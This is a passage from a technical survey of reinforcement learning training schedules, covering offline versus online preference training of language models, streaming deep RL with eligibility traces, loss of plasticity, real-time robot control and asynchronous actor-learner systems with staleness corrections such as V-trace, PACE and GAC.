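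This comparison held the amount of new data equal, so more experience cannot explain BREMEN's advantage. But the result covers one algorithm tested by its own developers, and it does not show how many deployments a network needs in general. The theory also measures the amount of experience and assumes that the learner can compute good estimates from it. A neural network can get worse during long training on unchanging data, as SPEQ did beyond 75,000 updates, so a schedule that collects enough information may still fail.

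### Language models between offline and online

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model on its own answers. One copy of the model generates the answers and another learns from them, so they must decide how often to bring the generating copy up to date. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies this interval, which it calls s. With s = 1 the copies synchronise after every update, with s = 100 they synchronise after every 100 updates, and with s = ∞ all the answers come from the original model.

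They mainly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(c) / π_ref(c)] − β log [π(r) / π_ref(r)] )

where c is the preferred answer, r is the rejected one, π gives the trained model's probability of an answer, and π_ref gives a reference model's. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has become twice as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one half as likely. The loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.626. DPO can use pairs from any source, so it works at every value of s. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but only with s = 1, because they considered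 its theory unclear for older answers.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known solution, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
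| DPO, s = ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline training achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on Math500, and synchronising every hundred updates achieved all of it. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points on Math500 and 4 to 7 on AMC23, so the order of the last four rows means little.

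For ordinary user requests, which have no single correct answer, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The next table gives results on two public tests of helpfulness, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, s = ∞ | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
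| DPO, s = 1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline training fell much further behind here. On ArenaHard, s = 10 was also clearly worse than s = 1 with this judge, although an older GPT-4 judge scored them almost equally, at 59.4 and 60.1. An interval of 100 was too unstable to use. These runs had only 1,000 prompts and a full pass took 32 updates, so the model would have seen each prompt about three times before getting any new answers. The longest safe interval therefore seems to depend on the amount and variety of data as well as the number of updates.

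Longer intervals can save time because many machines can generate all the answers for an interval in parallel, without waiting for the learner, though the amount saved depends on the implementation. Newer answers did not solve every problem, since in mathematics the model's word choice became much less varied during training at every finite interval. Offline training showed no such decline, but its answers all came from the unchanged original model, so they could not have revealed one.

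Lanchantin and colleagues also trained one task after the other. A model that had reached 58.7% on Math500 dropped to 33.3% after further training on user requests, which was lower than its score before any of this training. A model trained from the beginning on batches that mixed both kinds of prompt scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Evidently, frequent synchronisation does not prevent forgetting if a long phase contains only one kind of task.

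The experiments used a single starting model, and even at s = 10, the runs on user requests synchronised up to 150 times. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) presents a method called μ-GRPO that synchronises much less often. It generates answers in only four phases, each followed by 1,024 updates. The generating software can release its memory during these updates. The learner corrects for the age of the answers by comparing the current model's probabilities with those recorded when the answers were generated.

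The 2026 experiments cover five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They test μ-GRPO alongside ordinary GRPO, which is run at both the long interval and a short one of four updates. This design can separate the effect of rare generation from that of μ-GRPO's other changes, which alter how the loss treats outdated and below-average answers. The paper presents GRPO's tolerance of old answers as a way to generate faster and synchronise less. Four phases is close to the bandit figure for a few thousand steps, probably by coincidence. In bandit theory, phases should grow longer, and reward lost during training counts, though such losses matter little when a model is not yet serving users.

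## Learning at every step in real time

The theorems showing that an agent needs to switch only rarely between acting and learning assume that its environment stays the same. Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, and several of his colleagues doubt that an agent in the real world can rely on this. They argue that the agent should learn at every step for as long as it acts.

### A world larger than the agent

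The argument for learning at every step starts from the fact that an agent is part of the world, so it always has less capacity than the world does. According to *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), which credits the idea to Khurram Javed and Sutton, such an agent may be unable to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one to new experience. Researchers call this tracking and have also tried it in Go. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues add that a small agent must choose well which information to take in, keep and discard.

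Suppose an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict a quantity that flips between 0 and 1 every 100 steps. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 at every step. An agent that moves its prediction halfway to each new observation is badly wrong just after a flip but soon recovers, and its average squared error is about 0.013. The flips follow a fixed rule, but the agent can't store it, so from its point of view the world keeps changing. If the agent instead learns only in a pause at each flip, by averaging the last 100 observations, it always predicts the value from before the flip, and its squared error is 1 at every step.

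In this view, a policy frozen between learning phases is always out of date. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a household robot, a personal assistant and a planetary rover. None of them can have every useful experience before deployment, and the world may change afterwards. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objected even to the term "continual learning": "All learning is continual. We always act and we learn."

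In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience instead of human data. The prediction concerns the source of an agent's data, so it is compatible with learning in phases.

How much a frozen policy hurts performance depends on how fast the world changes compared with the time between phases. In the example, an agent that pauses every ten steps and averages its last ten observations has an average error of 0.1. If the quantity never flipped, pausing would add almost no error. The argument also requires that an agent can learn stably from one experience at a time, which deep networks failed to do for a long time.

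### Credit without a buffer

An agent can learn at every step from a replay buffer, as DQN nearly does, but a new experience affects it only when the agent samples that experience from the buffer. If the buffer holds a million transitions and each update draws 32 at random, a transition is first used after about 31,000 updates on average. A streaming agent instead learns from each transition as it arrives and then discards it. It may keep running averages, for example of the rewards, because these do not require stored transitions.

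The difficulty is that a reward may depend on something the agent did many steps earlier. Eligibility traces deal with this by keeping a fading record of how much each weight contributed to recent predictions. At each step, the agent computes

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

z ← γλz + ∇v(s)

w ← w + ηδz

Here v(s) is the estimated value of state s, and the temporal-difference error δ is the gap between this estimate and its bootstrapped target. The gradient ∇v(s) measures how strongly each weight in w affects the estimate. The trace z has one entry per weight and fades by a factor of γλ at each step, where λ is between 0 and 1. The step size is η.

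In the chain from A to B to C, with a table of values, the trace is one number per state, which goes up by 1 when the agent visits that state. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, each later step multiplies it by 0.72. When the agent first reaches the goal, the error is 1 and the traces of C, B and A are 1, 0.72 and 0.52. With a step size of 0.5, their values rise at once to 0.5, 0.36 and 0.26. One reverse pass through a buffer gave 0.5, 0.225 and 0.101, so here the trace assigns more credit to the early states without storing any transitions.

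The same totals can come from the λ-return, a weighted average of targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. PPO, a popular algorithm, gathers a short stretch of experience, learns from it and discards it. It uses the λ-return, so it has to wait for later steps before it can update. Elelimy and White (2026) explain in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the two methods match exactly only if the weights stay fixed during the episode. An agent that learns at every step changes its weights during the episode, so in practice the match is approximate.

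Exploration limits how far back Q-learning can assign credit. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) notes that the agent resets its trace to zero whenever it takes an action other than the one it rates highest. The rewards that follow such an action no longer show what the best policy would have earned from the earlier states.

### Why deep networks failed, and what changed

To test how much standard algorithms depend on their buffers, Elsayed and colleagues reduced the buffers of DQN, SAC and PPO to one transition. They tried 30 settings of each algorithm, running DQN on 58 Atari games and SAC and PPO on 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best setting for each task, the median score was close to that of random play. Older methods designed for streaming also did badly with deep networks. One of them, an actor-critic method that learns both a policy and a value function, diverged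 on 35 of the 50 control tasks. Small buffers did not restore good performance.

A batch averages over many samples, so one extreme reward or observation has a limited effect. Without a batch, it can move the weights a long way in a single step. Elsayed and colleagues developed a set of remedies called Stream-X, which they added to several streaming algorithms:

1. The agent rescales observations and rewards using running statistics, so that their size varies less between tasks and over time.
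2. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside the network on a similar scale, and about 95% of the weights start at zero, which reduces interference between different situations early in training.
3. An optimiser limits how far any weight can move in one step.

For each weight, the optimiser keeps a slowly fading maximum m of the size of its past updates u = δz:

m ← max(βm, |u|) and w ← w + ηu / (m + ε)

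where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because m is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than η. Suppose the updates to a weight are usually around 0.1 and one of 10 arrives. The weight moves by at most η, but m is now 10, so ordinary updates move it by only about a hundredth of η at first. With β = 0.99995, m takes about 14,000 steps to halve, so this protection can slow learning for a long time.

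The original version from October 2024 scaled all the weights' updates together, which made the updates smaller in larger networks. The results below come from a later revision with the new optimiser. A score of 0 means random play or worse, and 1 means the best average result of any method in the comparison.

| Method | Stored transitions | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| **Atari, 200 million frames** | | |
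| Stream-SARSA | None | 0.975 |
| Q-learning | None | 0.148 |
| DQN | 1 | Below 0.001 |
| DQN | 1 million | 0.662 |
| **Simulated control, 5 million steps** | | |
| Stream-RAC (actor-critic) | None | 0.519 |
| PPO | 1 | 0.072 |
| SAC | 1 | 0.044 |
| Better of PPO and SAC on each task | 2,048 for PPO, 1 million for SAC | 1.0 |

Each Stream-X algorithm used the same settings for every task in its domain, so tuning for each task does not explain its scores. However, the table does not compare streaming with replay methods stronger than DQN, such as Rainbow or MuZero. Replay also helps most when experience is scarce, and 200 million frames is a lot of experience. The buffered algorithms remained well ahead on the control tasks, the kind of task for which robots would need streaming.

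Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether learning at every step helps an agent cope with a changing world. A simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor whose friction switched between high and low every 2 million steps without warning. Stream-AC, another actor-critic version, recovered after each change. Each time a friction level came back, the agent's average return late in that period was at least as high as in the previous period with the same friction. SAC's performance collapsed at the first change and did not recover.

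Stale data can explain only part of SAC's failure. Just after a change, its million-transition buffer held mostly experience from the other floor, but after another million steps the old data were gone and SAC still performed badly. Smaller buffers did not solve the problem either. The experiment does not separate the benefit of having no buffer from that of normalisation and limited updates, though testing SAC with both of these additions would help.

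Streaming is most clearly useful when memory is too small for a large buffer. Stream-Q, based on Q-learning, learned Pong from images on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory. The network, trace and running statistics took up about 70 KB, whereas a million of the game's small frames would need about 1 GB. Over a 500,000-step run, the agent won about 45% of its games in the first 50,000 steps and 97% in the last 50,000.

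### Later streaming methods

Many optimisers give each weight its own step size, which changes during training. Elelimy and White proved that the updates still match the λ-return only if the step size is multiplied into the trace when the agent visits a state. Suppose the step size is 0.5 when the agent visits A in the chain and 0.1 when it reaches the goal. The correct change to A is 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26, but applying the later step size to the whole trace gives 0.05. The step sizes of Adam, a standard optimiser, cannot be multiplied into the trace this way.

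One optimiser limits how much an update changes the network's outputs. Agents using it matched Stream-X on simulated control and beat it on every game in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They also matched or beat PPO in most of the control environments. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, choosing the desired change in output and then finding a step size that roughly produces it. Its results are often comparable to those of methods with buffers.

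*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) adds memory to a streaming agent for tasks where the current observation is not enough to choose a good action, and reports results competitive with PPO. PPO is a fairly easy standard to meet on data efficiency, since it also discards data after a short time. These results therefore do not show that an agent can do without a large replay buffer when data are hard to collect.

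*Squeezing More from the Stream* relaxes the rules of streaming by allowing a small, fixed-size buffer and a target network, on the grounds that the real constraint on a device is having only one source of data. In robotics, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes four-legged walking and object handling as difficult and inefficient to learn from scratch by streaming. It instead studies streaming as a way for robots to adapt.

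### Networks that stop learning

An agent that never stops training may lose its ability to learn. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills but can still learn new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it by training networks on thousands of image tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

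Reinforcement learning agents can lose plasticity even when the environment stays the same, because the data they learn from changes with their behaviour. Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing.

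Keeping the weights small reduced the problem. A standard penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation, often helped, as did Shrink and Perturb, which adds small random changes to the weights. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the units that contribute least. It measures the usefulness q of each unit with a running average:

q ← 0.99q + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

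where h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing connections. A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not immediately disturb what the network has learned. It is then safe from replacement for a set number of updates. In one image experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. It works like the resets that Nikishin and colleagues used, but spreads them out in time and targets the least useful parts of the network.

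With continual backpropagation and slight L2 regularisation, PPO kept improving throughout 50 million steps at constant friction. It also largely kept its ability to adapt when the friction changed every 2 million steps.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a remedy for loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that the popular techniques Adam, dropout and normalisation made it worse in their tests. Stream-X, however, depends on layer normalisation, and Elsayed and colleagues cite evidence that layer normalisation protects plasticity. Differences in the tasks and the type of normalisation may explain the disagreement. Stream-AC kept adapting for 20 million steps without replacing any units, but Elsayed and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO and SAC, not with PPO plus continual backpropagation. They also cite about a dozen studies on maintaining plasticity, few of which also address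 forgetting.

An agent with separate learning phases that stores its data can also discard a network that no longer learns well and train a new one on all of it. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add substantial new data, though it can be very expensive for a large model. A strict streaming agent cannot do this because it keeps no past data.

### Learning on the machine that acts

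Simulators usually pause while an agent computes, but the real world keeps changing. Suppose a robot needs an action every 40 milliseconds, choosing one takes 5 ms, and one learning update takes 60 ms. If a single processor does both in turn, each cycle takes 65 ms, so the robot misses every second deadline. Choosing the action before the update shortens the reaction to a new observation from 65 ms to 5 ms, but the robot still acts only every 80 ms.

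| Arrangement | Time between actions | Updates per action |
|---|---|---|
| One processor, full update after each action | 80 ms | 1 |
| One processor, each update split across two gaps | 40 ms | 1/2 |
| One processor for acting, one for learning | 40 ms | 2/3 |
| One processor for acting, two for learning | 40 ms | 1 |
| One processor, learning only in a later phase | 40 ms | 1, with 90 minutes of learning per hour of acting |

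With two learning processors, each update starts before the previous one has finished, so it uses slightly outdated weights. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in data centres. Learning in a separate phase keeps the robot responsive on one processor, but the robot must stand still for longer than it acts.

Yuan and Mahmood (2022), in *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, measured the effect on a robotic arm with a camera. The arm used SAC to learn to reach a red target on a screen, or to follow it as it moved. The sequential version stopped to update after each action. The asynchronous versions learned in a separate process and always acted every 40 ms. Yuan and Mahmood ran each configuration five times, for two hours per run regardless of the number of steps.

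| Setting | Time between actions, sequential version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small images, 128 samples per update | 80 ms | Similar performance |
| Large images, 128 samples per update | 120 ms | Asynchronous better |
| Small images, 512 samples per update | 200 ms | Asynchronous better |

Acting twice as often did not help in the first setting. Yuan and Mahmood suggest that shorter steps make exploration less consistent and require value estimates to travel back through more steps. In the other two settings, the sequential version also gathered less data and made fewer updates, so slow reactions may not explain the whole difference. The sequential version lost more performance on the moving target than on the stationary one between the setting with the least computation and the one with 512 samples, as expected if slow reactions mattered.

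Sampling from the buffer and updating the network in two parallel processes made a clear further difference only with 512 samples. In the setting that needed the least computation, Yuan and Mahmood limited the asynchronous version to one update per action because more updates could make it settle early on a poor policy.

They note that sequential SAC could have acted every 40 ms with a tiny batch, but would not have learned properly. Stream-X, which Mahmood later helped develop, makes it practical to learn from a batch of one, so it may allow some agents to both act and learn in the time available on one processor.

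### When choosing an action is slow

With a large network, even choosing an action can take longer than the environment allows. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divide the reward an agent loses in real time into three parts:

total regret = learning + inaction + delay

The first part is the usual loss from exploring and learning. The second comes from steps when no action is ready and the agent falls back on a default behaviour, such as repeating the last command. If an action is due every 40 ms and one arrives every 80 ms, this happens on half the steps. In the worst case, this second loss continues at the same rate forever, however good the policy becomes.

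Staggered inference can remove the inaction. If an agent must act every 40 ms but takes 200 ms to choose an action, it runs five copies of the network that start 40 ms apart, so one finishes at each deadline. If all five started together, they would finish together and four of their actions would be unused.

Every action still depends on an observation that is 200 ms old. In the worst case, the regret from this delay grows in proportion to 1 − pᵏ, where k is the number of environment steps that pass while the agent computes and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With p = 0.9 and k = 5, this equals about 0.41, while in a fully predictable environment it is 0.

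Riemer and colleagues tested the method on games running at normal speed, with networks of up to a billion parameters. In Tetris, sequential agents with a million parameters or more did no better than random play, while staggered agents could perform much better even with very large networks. In Pokémon Blue, a network with 100 million parameters progressed faster when inference and learning ran asynchronously. On Atari, performance depended on how predictable the game was, consistent with the theory. Staggered agents could beat human scores at Krull despite a significant delay, but had difficulty with the unpredictable opponent in Boxing.

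These agents used DQN with a million-transition buffer, and Yuan and Mahmood's agents also used a buffer, so both sets of experiments concern the timing of computation, not streaming. The number of processes needed grew roughly in proportion to the time taken to choose an action. Riemer and colleagues gave each process its own processor core, and models that needed more than 40 processes ran across several machines. They did not test how many copies of a model could share one graphics processor, where memory and bandwidth would limit the gain.

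## Acting and learning at once on separate machines

In a data centre, some machines can do only an agent's acting while others do only its learning, and neither group waits for the other. This keeps expensive processors busy, but the learner trains on data from an older policy. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the older data delay learning by no more than the time saved by not waiting.

### Actors, a queue and a learner

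*IMPALA* (2018) introduced an actor-learner design that later systems built on. It works as follows:

1. Each actor copies the learner's latest weights, version v, and runs that policy in its own copy of the environment.
2. The actor records its observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability that its policy gave each action. It puts this rollout in a queue.
3. The learner takes a batch of rollouts from the queue and updates its weights. By then it has reached version v + k.
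4. The learner publishes its new weights, and each actor picks them up at its next refresh.

The number k is the staleness of the rollout. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that rollouts become stale because the learner has meanwhile trained on rollouts from other actors. In A3C, an older design, every actor computed its own updates. IMPALA's actors send only experience, so the learner can process large batches on a graphics processor (GPU). On DMLab-30, a set of simulated tasks, IMPALA scored 49.4% and agents based on A3C scored 23.8%, where 100% is human performance. IMPALA also had a new learning rule, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

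The learning rule, V-trace, corrects for staleness with the importance ratio π(a|s) / μ(a|s). Here μ is the policy that chose action a in state s, and π is the policy in training. A ratio of 2 means that the action is now twice as likely as it was, so it should count double. Because a few very large ratios could dominate an update, V-trace cuts them off at two limits, ρ_max and c_max:

ρᵢ = min(ρ_max, π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)) and cᵢ = min(c_max, π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ))

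target for V(sₜ) = V(sₜ) + Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ (cₜ ⋯ cᵢ₋₁) ρᵢ [ rᵢ + γV(sᵢ₊₁) − V(sᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the recorded steps from t onwards. Each bracket is the error in one step's prediction. The weight ρ scales that error, and the product of the c's determines how much of it reaches the earlier state.

In the five-cell world, an old detour from s3 up to s2 and back made s3 look worth 0.81 instead of 1. Suppose the old policy went up from s3 half the time, the current one does so 10% of the time, and the estimates for s3 and s2 are 1 and 0.9. The ratio for the upward move is 0.2, and its error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The other two steps have no error, so the detour lowers the target a fifth as much as before, to 1 − 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.962.

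### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used separate machines for acting and learning in 2018 and 2019 to train OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that also split the acting between two kinds of machine. CPUs ran the games, while a pool of GPUs chose the moves for about 60 games at a time. Other GPUs trained the policy with PPO and published new weights after every 32 updates.

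The learner processed a batch about every two seconds, and a new version appeared roughly once a minute. The games ran at half speed, so a 45-minute game took about 90 minutes, because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. The machines sent data from unfinished games about once a minute. If they had waited until a game ended, the data from its opening moves would have been about 2,700 updates old. Berner and colleagues report that keeping this delay short was beneficial. Each learning GPU drew random samples from its own buffer, so how often it reused a sample depended on how fast new ones arrived.

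In April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first program to beat the world champions at an esports game, though with only 17 of the game's 117 characters available. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

### Where the speed-up comes from

Most recent work on this schedule concerns language models, where a rollout is one answer, written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, reports that the longest answers can be more than 20 times the median length. A GPU is efficient when it generates many answers at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU and found that its output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128. The GPUs are therefore underused after the short answers in a batch are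 finished, until the last long ones end. Adding GPUs doesn't speed up a single long answer much.

Suppose 16 processors take 90 seconds to generate a batch but are busy only half that time, and then take 30 seconds to train on it. Generation takes 16 × 45 = 720 processor-seconds of work and training takes 480, for a total of 1,200. If all 16 processors were always busy, they would finish a batch every 75 seconds.

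| Arrangement | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| All 16 processors generate, then all 16 train | 120 s |
| 10 generate while 6 train, with no idle time in generation | 80 s |
| Perfect overlap | 75 s |
| Perfect overlap, if generation had already kept all 16 busy for 90 s | 120 s |

With 10 processors generating and 6 training, generation takes 72 seconds per batch and training takes 80, so training limits the overall speed. The last row shows that running both at once saves time only by using processors that would otherwise be idle.

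Lu and colleagues derive upper limits on the time per batch that follow the same logic:

taking turns: W + L
overlapping: W + L / (α + 1)

W is the time the work would take if every processor were always busy, L is the time for the longest answer, and α is the largest staleness the system allows. With W = 75 and L = 45 seconds, the limit falls from 120 seconds at α = 0 to 97.5 at α = 1, 90 at α = 2 and 80 at α = 8. Allowing one version of lag removes half of the avoidable waiting, and each further version removes less.

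Their experiments showed a similar pattern. With one split of GPUs between generation and training, a limit of 1 raised output by 28% compared with taking turns, a limit of 2 raised it by 64%, and higher limits gave no further increase. A limit of 2 was enough in most configurations they tried.

### When the weights change in the middle of an answer

New weights often arrive while a long answer is still unfinished. Piché and colleagues' system, PipelineRL, pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues the same answer:

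1. The actor writes the next token of every answer in progress.
2. It sends finished answers to the learner's queue and starts new ones in their place.
3. After each update, the learner sends its new weights directly to the actor, which uses them from the next token onwards.

Several versions of the model may generate parts of one answer, so the earliest tokens are the most out of date. The largest lag, in versions, is the time needed to generate the longest answer divided by the time between updates, rounded up. If an answer takes five minutes and the model is updated every 20 seconds, the first tokens are 15 versions old when the answer is finished.

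*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan in which one version of the model writes each answer from beginning to end. The system keeps several versions running on different groups of processors, so an old version can finish its long answers while the newest one starts fresh ones. The set of active versions moves forward only when every answer from the oldest has gone to training. Using one version for each answer also saves computation. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already written, and these remain valid only for the same weights. When DORA moves an unfinished answer to another processor, it can move the stored results too instead of recomputing them, which cut generation time by 9% in one test.

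The speed-ups below are the developers' own measurements. The figure for AReaL, an earlier system that separates generation from training, comes from a description in *Relax* (2026).

| System | Largest reported speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 2.77 times | Training speed |
| PipelineRL | About 2 times | Time to reach a given reward in mathematics |
| ROLL Flash | 2.24 times | Output in mathematics |
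| ROLL Flash | 2.72 times | Speed on simulated household tasks |
| DORA | 2.12 times | Output of a 32-billion-parameter model |

Piché and colleagues adapted PipelineRL to imitate a system that alternates between generation and training, then estimated how fast such a system would run on 128 GPUs. Their comparison therefore does not use a separately built competitor. Hu and colleagues report that DORA's output on 128 GPUs was 2.12 times that of an alternating system, but only 1.11 times that of one that interrupted long answers and resumed them later. DORA cut the part of generation that did not overlap with training from 14.9 minutes to 1.8, a factor of 8.2, but the full training step became only 1.56 times as fast. They put the overall speed-up in Meituan's production use, which included a model with about 500 billion parameters, at 2 to 4 times.

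Higher output is useful only if the model learns enough from it. Piché and colleagues express this as

learning speed = improvement per sample × samples per second

Their system doubled the second factor without lowering the first. They compared it with the fastest stable version of taking turns, which made 32 updates on each collection of answers, because training with 64 diverged.

### Staleness from writing and staleness from waiting

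An answer can become stale in two places, which Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate with a simple identity:

average staleness = (1/T) Σ (c − vₜ) + (j − c)

Suppose an answer has T tokens, and version vₜ of the model generated token t. The learner was at version c when the answer was finished and at version j when it used the answer. The average staleness is the sum of two terms. The first is c minus the average of vₜ, which is the staleness from generation, and the second is j − c, which is the staleness from waiting in the queue. For example, suppose version 10 generates the first half of an answer and version 12 generates the rest. If the learner is at version 12 when the answer is finished and uses it at version 17, the average staleness is 6, of which 1 comes from generation and 5 from waiting.

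The two parts of staleness have different remedies. Long answers take time to write, so some generation staleness is unavoidable unless updates become slower or less frequent. Waiting builds up when the actors produce answers faster than the learner can use them. The extra answers do not help the learner, which is already at capacity, and each update makes every queued answer one version older.

Li and colleagues' method, PACE, therefore discards part of the surplus. If N answers are waiting and the target is N*, it aims to reject a share of

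(N − N*) / N

or none if the queue is below the target. With 150 answers waiting and a target of 100, it rejects a third. It chooses the ones with the most staleness, but discounts the generation part if the updated model would still give similar probabilities to the text already written. Without this discount, the filter would tend to throw away long answers, which often belong to harder problems.

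They tested PACE on six sets of competition mathematics problems. In the first test, a model with 8 billion parameters answered directly. In the second, a model with 4 billion parameters could run code and use the results. The scores are average percentages of correct answers from each run's best evaluation.

| Training | Direct answers | Answers with code |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 41.07 | 45.06 |
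| Overlapping, nothing rejected | 36.34 | 29.24 |
| PACE, ranking by staleness from writing only | 36.15 | 44.18 |
| PACE, ranking by full staleness with no discount | 39.20 | 45.82 |
| PACE | 41.29 | 47.91 |

In a timing test on six GPUs, an update took 97.01 seconds when the processors took turns, 26.19 seconds with plain overlap and 28.22 seconds with PACE. PACE kept nearly all the time saved and also recovered the lost accuracy. But Li and colleagues held the division of processors fixed, and the persistent surplus of answers suggests too many processors were generating. Moving some to training might have shortened the queue without wasting any answers. ROLL Flash avoids such waste by never starting an answer that would exceed its limit.

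### How much staleness a model tolerates

Published limits vary widely. Lu and colleagues found that limits of 2 and 8 gave about the same accuracy as taking turns, even under plain GRPO. Hu and colleagues found that a limit of 3 slowed learning moderately compared with a limit of 1 over 100 training steps. In Li and colleagues' tests, larger limits slowed early learning, most clearly at 8.

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) report much worse results. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with plain GRPO on answers from a copy of the model that was a fixed number of updates old. Training was stable with fresh answers, but it collapsed and did not recover with older ones. The collapse came near step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, near step 150 with a lag of 16, and near step 130 with a lag of 32.

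These findings conflict less than they seem to. A limit of 8 allows many answers to be fresher than that, while Xu and colleagues kept the lag at 8 throughout. The groups also used different models and settings. A lag of one version can mean a small or a large change in the policy, depending on the step size and the batch. Training that looks stable after 100 steps might still fail later, as the run with a lag of 8 did. The preference training that synchronised copies every 100 updates used a different loss, so its results don't provide a safe limit for GRPO either.

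Piché and colleagues therefore measured the mismatch between policies directly, using the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / (N Σ wᵢ²)

The w's are the importance ratios of N samples. If they are all equal, the ESS is 1. If four samples have ratios of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the ESS is 64 / (4 × 28) = 0.57, so they are worth only a little more than two fresh samples. PipelineRL had a larger maximum lag than any of the runs that alternated between acting and learning, but only a minority of its tokens were that outdated, and its ESS was similar to that of a run with only 8 updates per collection of answers.

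### Capping the weights

Importance ratios are harder to use for language models than for games with short rollouts. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Piché and colleagues capped the ratios at 5. A cap prevents a few answers from dominating an update, but it biases the update because those answers count less than they should.

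PPO avoids large changes by limiting the ratio to a narrow range, usually between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, outside which an action stops influencing the update. For stale data this limit is in the wrong place, since it is measured from the policy that generated the answer. A modified version, decoupled PPO, measures it from a more recent policy, π_prox:

J = E min( R · π/μ, R · (π_prox/μ) · clip(π/π_prox, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) )

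R measures how good the answer was, and clip() moves a number outside the range to the nearest end. Suppose the old policy gave a token in a good answer a probability of 0.10, the recent policy gives it 0.20, and ε = 0.2. Ordinary PPO would stop raising the token's probability at 0.12. The recent policy is already past that point, so the token would not contribute to the update. Decoupled PPO keeps raising the probability until it reaches 0.24. The factor π_prox/μ = 2 corrects for the age of the data, and the clipping separately limits the size of the new step.

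Xu and colleagues' method, GAC, changes the update instead of the ratios. They noticed that successive updates normally point in almost unrelated directions but begin to line up when the data is stale. At a lag of 16, this started around step 80, before the collapse at step 150. Repeated updates in one direction can move the policy too far before new answers reveal the problem. GAC shrinks the part of an update that points along the previous one, and skips the update if the two are very closely aligned. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8% accuracy on seven mathematics tests when trained on fresh answers. At a lag of 16, it averaged 48.0% with plain GRPO and 53.7% with GAC.

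### What a convergence analysis adds

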